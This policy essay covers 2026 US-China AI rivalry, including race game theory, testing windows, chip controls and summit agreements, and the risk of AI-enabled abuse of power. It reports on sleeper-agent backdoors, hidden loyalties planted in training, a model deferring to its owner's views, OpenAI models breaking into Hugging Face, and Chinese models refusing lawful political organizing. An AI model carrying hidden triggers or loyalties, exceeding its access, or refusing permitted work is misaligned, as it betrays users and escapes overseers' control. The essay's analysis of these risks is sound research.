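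For each major model, the government could record when the company first used it internally, when officials first tested it, when they found a serious problem and when someone acted. If officials usually received a model months after its first internal use, faster testing would not help much. If they received it early and found the problem within a week, but the White House took two months to respond, CAISI would need the authority to act on its findings more than it would need additional engineers.

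## Does rivalry between the two countries leave room to steer?

Officials who fully understood a model's dangers might still allow its release if they expected a rival country to release a similar one soon afterwards. President Trump reasons this way in public. Weeks before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, he asked American AI companies not to slow down, so that the United States would stay ahead of China, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has called not being first a leading risk. If Chinese leaders think the same way, neither government can restrain its companies, even if both would prefer that everyone slow down.

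That conclusion depends on what each government would do if it knew that the other had slowed down. Two small games show why.

### Two kinds of race

In both tables below, the first number is the outcome for the United States, the second is the outcome for China, and higher numbers are better. A government "slows" if it makes its companies delay dangerous work, and "races" if it doesn't.

Suppose first that a lead in AI is so valuable that each government would most like to race while the other holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon, applied in 2025 to the race to general AI.

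| Prisoner's dilemma | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| US races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The United States does better by racing, whether China slows or races. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if China slows, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed.

If racing were so dangerous, even for the winner, that each government would most want both to slow down, the two would be in what game theorists call an assurance game. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai comes close to this view when it argues that no country can remain immune to AI's risks.

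| Assurance game | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US slows | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| US races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here the United States does best by doing what it expects China to do, whether that is slowing or racing. If it thinks China will slow with probability *q*, slowing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so slowing is better when *q* is above one half.

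Verification is therefore enough to solve the assurance game. If each side is 40 percent confident that the other will slow down, and inspectors raise that to 60 percent, both will slow down without any threat of punishment.

In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence alone doesn't give either government a reason to stop racing, because racing is one point better at every value of *q*. Inspectors help only if catching a cheater has consequences. Suppose the two governments play the game every month, and each goes back to racing permanently once it catches the other cheating. A cheater gets 4 points a month until caught and 2 afterwards, while an honest player gets 3. If the contest continues from one month to the next with probability *δ*, and inspectors need *k* months to catch a cheater, honesty is the better choice when *δ*^*k* is more than one half. Inspectors therefore have six months to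 catch a cheater if the chance that somebody wins for good is 10 percent each month, but only one month if it is 30 percent. A large prize for the winner would leave them even less time.

The penalty could also come from customers. In the model from *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), a developer that ignores safety may be found out and then earns nothing. If a government that raced alone faced the same penalty in the prisoner's dilemma, racing would no longer be its better choice once the chance of discovery passed 25 percent.

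### The race to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The teams also differ in enmity, *e*. At *e* = 0, a team is equally happy for a rival to win safely, while at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

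When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses as much safety as it can without tempting the runner-up to overtake it. If the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to *s* − Δ. It then gets *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile when *s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or *s* > Δ/*e*, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/*e*, or at 1 if Δ/*e* is larger than 1.

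The winner's AI has a 20 percent chance of being safe when the lead is 0.2 and enmity between the teams is complete. If enmity falls to 0.4, the chance rises to 50 percent. Halving enmity raises the chance as much as doubling the lead, and a policy that increases both by the same proportion leaves the chance unchanged.

In the model, teams also take more risk on average when they know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a reason to cut safety. This is a problem for supporters of transparency, but it does not count against all verification, since inspectors could confirm that a company is keeping to an agreed limit without revealing how good its AI models are.

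Later researchers have changed several of the model's assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds an agreement to share the winner's profits, which makes losing less painful, so teams are less tempted to skimp on safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the race lasts many rounds, and the setback from ignoring safety hits only the team that ignored it. That assumption fits a company whose product fails, but not an engineered pandemic, which would also harm others. The paper analyzes when unsafe development leaves society worse off, since a rule that slows everyone down also delays the benefits.

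People may also race when the payoffs give them little reason to. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices were faster and paid more immediately, but they raised the player's own risk of losing everything, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. The data did not support the expected difference in behavior between the groups. Early habits, the opponent's behavior and fear of falling behind explained players' choices better than the maximum risk did. Volunteers playing for small sums are a poor guide to how presidents would act, but the results suggest that evidence of greater danger may not be enough to make rivals cautious.

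All of these models treat each side as a single player, and this may be their biggest weakness as a description of the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other if China had no AI industry. Congress could slow that race without Beijing's consent by applying one rule to every American developer.

### From 90 days to 30

The clearest case of rivalry weakening an American policy is the June order on voluntary testing. A draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. Trump canceled the signing planned for May 21, telling reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead," as the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). The order he signed on June 2 allowed 30 days. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations also attributes the change to worries about competition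 with China.

Lobbying is another explanation. Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Industry insiders wanted a review window of about two weeks, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. The companies had a commercial reason to want a short review, and the rivalry with China gave them an argument that a president would listen to. Outsiders cannot tell whether the commercial interest or the rivalry mattered more.

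The argument about the lead was also weaker than it sounded, because a review delays a model's release but the developer can keep training the next one. During a 90-day review, companies would have lost sales and user feedback, and perhaps some customers to rivals, but the harm to the country's research lead would have been much smaller. The review might even have slowed Chinese developers a little, since they can learn from an American model's answers only after they get access to it.

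### Chinese models in American companies

Trump said in September that the United States was ahead by "at least a year," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The gap looks much smaller for models that customers can use. On December 3, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was about three months behind the best closed ones. In October, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the national lead may be longer than either figure.

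Many American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt. In a November report, the Republican chairs of two House committees named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warn that removing them later would take years.

This limits what an American rule alone can achieve. If Congress delayed an American model for a year, customers and criminals could use a Chinese model that was nearly as good. The dangerous ability would still spread, and American companies would lose business.

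But a few months can be useful. When Anthropic restricted Mythos in April, its partners got time to repair their software before attackers had anything comparable. A domestic rule could secure the same delay every time, even if Chinese developers caught up half a year later. It could not by itself provide the one or two extra years Amodei asked for in September, so his plan included an understanding with China.

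### Chips

Washington has tried to lengthen its lead by limiting China's access to advanced AI chips. But by the May 2026 summit, the administration had eased its controls on some chips, including Nvidia's H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* (2026). China had suspended, until November, some of its own controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need.

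On November 16, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules again. Chinese companies had been using advanced American chips in data centers outside China. Exporters now need a license to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

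The Trump administration is divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department was too slow to restrict certain Nvidia chips. Trump put off tougher limits, saying it would be unwise to "insult China" just before he arrived there. He also suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced (CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026)).

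In the Armstrong model's terms, chip controls increase the American lead and probably increase enmity. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) argue that further controls would only push Chinese companies toward self-sufficiency. If they are right, the controls will extend the American lead for a limited time. The extra time makes AI safer only if Washington uses it for testing and repairs, but Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes."

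### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a bigger subject each time. After the May summit in Beijing, the White House's main summary, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covered Boeing aircraft, soybeans and beef but not AI. China's main summary, an official briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi, also left AI out. Four days later, however, a Chinese spokesperson confirmed that the leaders had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent had already said the two countries would set up a "protocol," especially to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

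The September summit in Washington produced more. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's account, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), matches it on both points but uses "AI" instead of "Super Intelligence."

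Before the November meeting, Bessent said he wanted the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgment in control and warn each other directly about serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. He said the leaders agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)).

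| Meeting | Confirmed by both governments | Reported by one government |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Talks between the governments on AI | US: a protocol to keep models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September | A regular dialogue and a channel for incidents | US: both leaders will use the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November | AI should stay under human control | US: no autonomous AI in major military actions; China: more cooperation on AI |

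Neither government has announced a limit on training or releasing models, or a right to inspect the other's companies. The agreements could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's models had broken into a Chinese bank instead of Hugging Face in July, Beijing might have spent a week believing the US government was responsible. In a case like that, a quick message through the incident channel could explain what had happened, though Beijing would have to believe it.

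The agreements tell us much less about whether either side is slowing down, because both governments could have signed everything agreed so far while still intending to race at full speed. Trump wrote before the September summit that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, while Xi emphasized human control (Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026)).

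### Restraint without an agreement

Both governments also restrained their own companies in 2026 without waiting for the other. Washington took Fable offline for about 18 days and had OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 for 13 days. Beijing proposed export controls that would cover China's best models, and Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot weakened or withheld models with strong hacking abilities. Neither government would have done this if it had believed that any delay would let its rival win.

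Some of these measures were part of the rivalry. The Fable directive targeted foreigners, and China's draft would keep certain technologies from foreign buyers. The delay of GPT-5.6 is better evidence of room to steer, because it held up American customers too. Tencent's weakening of Hy4 also affected customers inside China, although no public order required it. These cases show that governments and companies can accept delays of days or weeks, and some loss of capability, for their own protection. They are weak evidence that either country would accept a year-long pause.

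A country with a lead can also choose to use part of it for safety. In the Armstrong model the leader does this automatically, but a real company has rivals at home. If Anthropic spent three months on extra tests, OpenAI might overtake it long before Moonshot did. Only a rule covering all American developers would let the country use its lead this way without putting the most careful company at a disadvantage.

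Secrecy makes steering harder. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages governments to hide their work and makes cooperation on safety research more difficult. If a government doesn't know how far ahead it is, it may not dare to use its lead.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher way to restrain a rival in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's project rather than let it gain a decisive advantage through superintelligence. It would corrupt a training run through a cyberattack or, in the extreme case, bomb data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction,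 and think it already describes the situation. To make it more stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centers far from cities, and some mutual inspection.

The threat of sabotage is meant to lower the payoff from racing alone. If that payoff fell from 4 to 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, each government would prefer to slow down whenever it expected the other to do so. The dilemma would become an assurance game, and verification would be enough to solve it.

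Critics doubt that the threat would work. The RAND analysts Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argued in 2025 that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if attacked, while this plan requires it to strike first, over a project that might be harmless. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Wildeford and Delaney question whether a government could recognize a bid for dominance in time, and whether sabotage would do more than delay it.

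Events in 2026 support the worry that states would struggle to recognize how far a rival has progressed. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR needed 11 weeks to measure how fast the company was progressing. Chinese spies may see more than the public does, but they would be judging a fast-changing program from incomplete stolen information, and a wrong judgment could start a war. Supporters can reply that states will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it. That is a good reason to agree on warnings and inspections, but it does little to support relying on sabotage.

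### How to tell which race this is

The present competition doesn't show which game the two countries are playing, because a government that expects its rival to race will race in either one. Friendly summits don't settle the question either, since governments give up little by talking.

A government's response to good evidence that the other has slowed down would show whether the rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma, in which it would keep racing to take advantage, or an assurance game, in which it would slow down too. Nobody could observe this in 2026, because neither government offered a limit that the other could check.

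A narrow agreement would make it possible to test whether mutual assurance is enough. Both governments could promise to hold back any model above a certain level of hacking ability until software companies had repaired the flaws it found, and let testers from both countries confirm that the limit was holding. If either government then pressed its companies to release such models while the other country's companies were waiting, mutual assurance would clearly not be enough. The answer might differ by subject. Neither government gains much if terrorists get a model that can design a virus, so the two governments may be in an assurance game over biological weapons and a prisoner's dilemma over military AI.

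The incident channel could provide a smaller test sooner. If one government used it to report an accident that the other had not noticed at one of the reporting country's own companies, it would give up a secret to reduce a shared danger.

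## Would more state control make abuse of power more or less likely?

A government that can make AI companies obey could use that power to stop a dangerous release, or to spy on its opponents and stay in office. Leaving the companies alone carries a similar danger, because about 25 unelected people have the final say over the five leading American developers. If AI systems come to do much of the work of running an economy and an army, whoever gives them orders could become very hard to remove from power.

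Company leaders have money, the best models and the engineers who understand them, but they have no army, and a court can send them to prison. A head of government controls soldiers, police and tax inspectors, but an American president faces elections, independent judges and a Congress that controls spending. In China, the courts and the legislature answer to the Communist Party, which Xi Jinping leads. Moving a decision from a company to the state is therefore riskier in China than in the United States, where the risk depends on how well elections, judges and Congress restrain the president.

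### How AI could make a coup easier

Rulers have always needed other people's cooperation. On the night of December 3, 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided using force, and the special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag lawmakers out. The lawmakers voted to end martial law less than three hours after Yoon declared it.

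Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, of the research organization Forethought, argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. A ruler whose drones, police systems and civil service run on AI needs the cooperation of far fewer people. Developers could make the systems loyal to one person, openly or through hidden training. If only a small group can use the most capable models, its opponents cannot plan, investigate or defend their computers as well as the group can. A company leader could also take each of these steps, though in a different form.

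| Step | Head of government | Company leader |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who might refuse | Soldiers, police and civil servants | Engineers and security staff, who might resign or warn outsiders |
| AI obeys one person | Can order military systems to obey the leader | Can hide a loyalty during training, even in models that the government buys |
| Few others have the best models | Can classify a model or restrict its release | Can keep a model for internal use |

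In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped to reverse the board's decision to fire Sam Altman by threatening to resign en masse. If AI had been doing most of the research, the staff would have had much less influence, for good or ill.

A company leader would still need armed force to seize power. Davidson and his colleagues describe ways to get it, such as planting a hidden loyalty in military AI or building robots that the company controls. Helping a politician seize power looks easier, since the politician already commands troops. A close partnership between a president and a single developer may therefore be more dangerous than either acting alone.

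Some of the technical steps are already possible on a small scale. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. The experiment shows that a developer could ship a model with hidden behavior, although making a model respond to one simple trigger is much easier than making it serve someone loyally in unforeseen situations. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering questions on controversial subjects. xAI then changed the model's instructions. There is no public evidence that Musk had asked for the behavior, so a model can apparently start deferring to its owner without anyone intending it.

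Soldiers are harder to replace with AI than office staff are, because armies still need people to move, load and repair weapons. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over autonomous weapons matters beyond the contract partly because requiring a human to decide each attack means that someone can still refuse.

The mechanism also helps distinguish safer kinds of state control from more dangerous ones. An official who can only stop a release, as under the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, can punish a company or favor its rivals but cannot use the model to run a police force. A government-run project would let officials decide what a model is trained to do, who may use it and whom it obeys, which is most of what a coup would require.

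### One project or several

Supporters of a single national project think concentrating AI development would make it safer. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this claim for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. It compares one project with several on racing, security and power.

A single national project would end most racing between American companies. It could also pool their computing power, lengthen the lead over China and use part of that lead to work on safety. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and Washington would find it politically hard to pause a project it had created to beat China. Rivalry also has some benefits, since companies examine each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could reduce the worst racing without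 a merger.

The case for one project is stronger on security, because there would be fewer systems to defend and more money and government help for defending them. But a single project would also be a more tempting target, and a very large one could have more employees and buildings to protect than several small ones. The government could instead require or provide strong security at each company.

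Forethought thinks centralizing AI development in a single project would do the most harm by concentrating power. With several developers, experts at one company can notice and expose misconduct at another, and each company has to sell access to good models or lose customers. A single project would face neither pressure and would work more closely with the White House. Officials could let outside companies adapt the project's models and compete to sell them, but they could cancel that policy, whereas competing developers have to sell access to survive. Forethought's note concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralization is probably harmful overall.

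Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that a government project would make abuse of power less likely. He thinks chief executives with superintelligence could overthrow the US government. He points out that the United States controls nuclear weapons through a single chain of command, constrained by laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders, rather than by giving several companies their own arsenals. He contrasts these institutions, which have lasted for centuries, with the special governance of AI companies, which he says collapsed the first time it was tested.

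He is right about the companies' record, and executives deserve no more trust than officials. But AI could replace the officers who refuse illegal orders, so the long record of these institutions is weaker evidence of how a government would act if machines carried out its orders. Unlike AI, a nuclear arsenal also can't read citizens' messages or staff a ministry, so a president who misused it would still need millions of people to run the country.

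*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which considers what a national effort would need, accepts that traditional checks were not designed for the power of superintelligence. It calls for something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no single person or group could use the technology unchecked. But an AI project would need a stronger rule than the nuclear one, because an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. Other people authenticate the order and carry it out, with no formal vote on whether it is wise.

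Several governments could also lead a project together. Forethought's January 2026 note *AGI and World Government* argues that because the first AGI project might grow into something like a world government, there is a stronger case for a coalition of democracies to lead it, with fixed voting shares and an arrangement that expires. The member governments could then check one another. But the coalition would have to agree on each major decision, and the United States would have to give allies a real vote over technology that its own companies built.

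The Pentagon dispute is a small test of how well having several AI companies limits a government's power. Anthropic's refusal let the public learn what the Pentagon had asked for, but it did little to restrict the military, because OpenAI was willing to sign. Having several suppliers protects customers from a domineering company better than it protects citizens from a government, which can choose the supplier most willing to comply.

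### A state too strong or too weak

Limiting the state as much as possible would not remove the danger. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) applies the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are both strong and keep each other in check. AI could push a country out of the corridor toward either a "despotic Leviathan" that watches and controls everyone or an "absent Leviathan" that cannot protect people from companies, criminals or armed groups with better AI than its own.

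The first danger comes partly from automated monitoring. A city may have thousands of cameras but too few officers to watch them, and AI could watch them all. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's driving software, which had learned from human drivers to roll through stop signs at empty intersections. In 2022 the US road safety regulator had Tesla recall the software. Police usually ignore drivers who do the same, and legislators write many laws expecting such leniency. If officials could detect every minor offense, they would have a reason to investigate almost any opponent.

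The second danger is that a weak state could become a despotic one. A government that cannot stop AI-enabled fraud or attacks on hospitals may lose public support, and frightened voters may then accept emergency powers they would otherwise reject.

*Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (2026) uses language models to score where countries stand. It places the United States inside the corridor and China, since 1949, outside it on the side of state dominance. These scores add little to Acemoglu and Robinson's own judgment, because the models had probably been trained on their book or on discussions of it.

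A state's strength also varies by task. The American government has about 30 people at its main AI testing office but a vast intelligence service. It could become much better at supervising developers without becoming better at watching citizens, or the reverse. Whether more state capacity protects liberty depends on which of these abilities grows, and the government has been building its capacity for surveillance for much longer.

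### How Chinese models treat politics

China is an example of a state that sets political rules for AI. Developers there must uphold "Core Socialist Values" and get clearance before opening a service to the public. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, and changed only the names of the cities and the government.

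| Models | Refused when about China | Refused when about a foreign democracy | Refused when about an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave detailed help with organizing a petition in a Canadian city, but declined to do the same for Chinese cities and suggested official channels instead.

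The Chinese models refused 59.7 percent of requests to organize or mobilize others, against 32.6 percent of requests that only expressed an opinion. Even among requests that supported the government, organizing raised the refusal rate from 23.6 to 53.7 percent. Earlier research on Chinese internet censorship similarly found that censors cared more about collective action than about criticism. But the models also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anybody. When Liu and colleagues asked the models to sort the requests instead of answering them, three of the four distinguished criticism from organizing almost every time, so the broad refusals did not come from mixing up the two.

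The experiment cannot show that regulation caused the difference. Training data, general caution and company policy could all contribute, and the American models also treated China as more sensitive than other places. On a separate set of harmful requests, the Chinese models' extra caution about politics, compared with the American models, was not statistically significant. The much larger gap between responses to requests that differed only in the country named is harder to explain without political sensitivity, and the 2023 rules give companies an obvious reason for that sensitivity.

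Censorship of this kind is harder to see than a deleted post, because only the person who asked sees the refusal. The models avoided the question without openly refusing in 23 percent of their political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Refusals caused by censorship can also be mistaken for safety measures. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with information operations, found that censorship explained part of two Chinese developers' results. A model that avoids the subject of China altogether will refuse to write some propaganda, but it will also refuse to write accurate claims that appear in human rights reports.

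These effects matter for power as well as speech. In November 2022, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against strict Covid controls, and Beijing dropped most of them within two weeks, though the protests were probably only one of the causes. But where voters can't remove a leader, organizing is one of the few ways to exert pressure, and it is the activity these models are least likely to help with.

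### Surveillance and retaliation in the United States

American officials have no comparable power over what chatbots tell the public, though they have tried to influence it through government purchasing. In July 2025 Trump signed an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order does not cover models that companies sell to other customers. It is reasonable to expect a government tool to be neutral, but officials judge what counts as neutral, and a developer may find it cheaper to train one model that satisfies them and sell it to everyone than to maintain a separate model for the government.

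The dispute over surveillance concerns what the law already allows. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies can buy similar data from commercial brokers without one. According to a report for the Director of National Intelligence, declassified in 2023, such data reveals sensitive facts about nearly everyone. Until recently, a shortage of analysts limited what agencies could do with it. AI removes that limit without any change in the law, just as it could remove a ruler's dependence on soldiers. This supports Amodei's worry that "all lawful uses" would permit too much, although it does not show that the Pentagon planned such surveillance.

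The courts disagree about whether officials retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Even if there was no retaliation, the case shows how an official can hurt a company with a power that Congress created for another purpose. But a company can at least challenge an open punishment in court, as Anthropic did with some success.

### Whom the public trusts

Americans do not clearly trust either the government or AI companies more. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62 percent of US adults had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59 percent had little or none in companies to develop and use it responsibly. AI experts were about equally doubtful of the two, at 53 percent for the government and 55 percent for companies. These small differences mean little because regulating AI is a different job from developing and using it.

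Trust in the government also depends on who runs it. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54 percent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36 percent of Democrats. Supporters of state control should expect their opponents to hold the same powers within a few years. Gallup found in 2025 that 80 percent of Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and that 72 percent thought independent experts should do the safety testing. Opinion may have changed since the confrontations of 2026.

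### Safeguards

No single safeguard covers every step toward an abuse of power. For example, a court can undo an open punishment, but it cannot rule on a hidden loyalty that nobody has found.

| Safeguard | What it helps to prevent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separating owner from regulator | Officials protecting or directing a company for profit | Both may answer to the same president |
| Court review | Punishing a company or critic without legal grounds | Slow, and useless against secret acts |
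| Legislative oversight | Secret programs and unlimited budgets | Weak when the president's party controls Congress |
| Published rules for model behavior | Quiet changes to whom a model serves | Outsiders must be able to test the model |
| Logs of government use | Unlawful surveillance or orders | Someone independent must read them |
| Whistleblower protection | Hidden loyalties and concealed dangers | Works only while people do the work |
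| Access for several branches and both parties | One group's monopoly on the best models | More places from which a model could be stolen |

Published rules would address the second step toward a coup most directly. Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, including the developer's own executives. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its published guidelines for model behavior, already rules out uses such as mass surveillance and persecution. In a real crisis, though, a model may be unable to tell whether an order is lawful. Yoon, for example, claimed constitutional authority for martial law. A more practical rule might require approval from a second branch of government before the model helps to detain legislators or close a court.

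Under the September ruling against Anthropic, a developer that trains its model to refuse even an illegal order could lose its Pentagon contracts. Congress could prevent this by listing refusals that agencies must accept. That would also address Hegseth's complaint, since elected legislators would set the limits instead of a supplier.

Somebody must check that a model follows its published rules and no others. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a secret goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to the model failed. Inspectors checking whether a model is secretly loyal to someone would probably also need access to its weights and training data, at government projects as well as at companies.

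*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes the safeguards a government-run project would need. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over major decisions, such as training a new model or giving a system wider permissions. The people who measure risks would work separately from those who manage them. Staff could object anonymously through a representative, and this channel would have to resolve objections, not just record them. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying a US intelligence system called CRITIC, which in its first year cut the time for critical news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under an hour.

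Faster warnings help only if the president is not the source of the danger. A board would also need protection from dismissal. In January 2025, Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the officials who investigate misconduct inside agencies, in one night. A federal judge later ruled the firings unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Congress could strengthen its oversight by getting its own access to the models that the executive branch uses. Covert operations offer a partial precedent for sharing such secrets across parties. For the most sensitive operations, a president may limit notice to eight congressional leaders, normally four from each party. But those leaders can do little with what they learn, because they can't discuss it with most of their colleagues. A similar group for AI would need technical staff and the right to see logs of how the government uses the models.

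The logs will matter more as AI takes over work inside agencies and companies. Today an engineer who is told to train a model to favor the chief executive can refuse or report the order. If an AI system does the training, there may be nobody to object, and the log of the instruction may be the only evidence. The logs should therefore go to a court or inspector outside the chain of command as they are made, so that the person who gave the order cannot delete them.

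Most of these safeguards depend on courts, legislators or journalists who can defy the government, so they would do little in China. Foreign researchers can still inspect the models that Chinese companies publish. The October export draft would let Beijing restrict future releases. If it did, outsiders would be less able to check what a model had been trained to hide.
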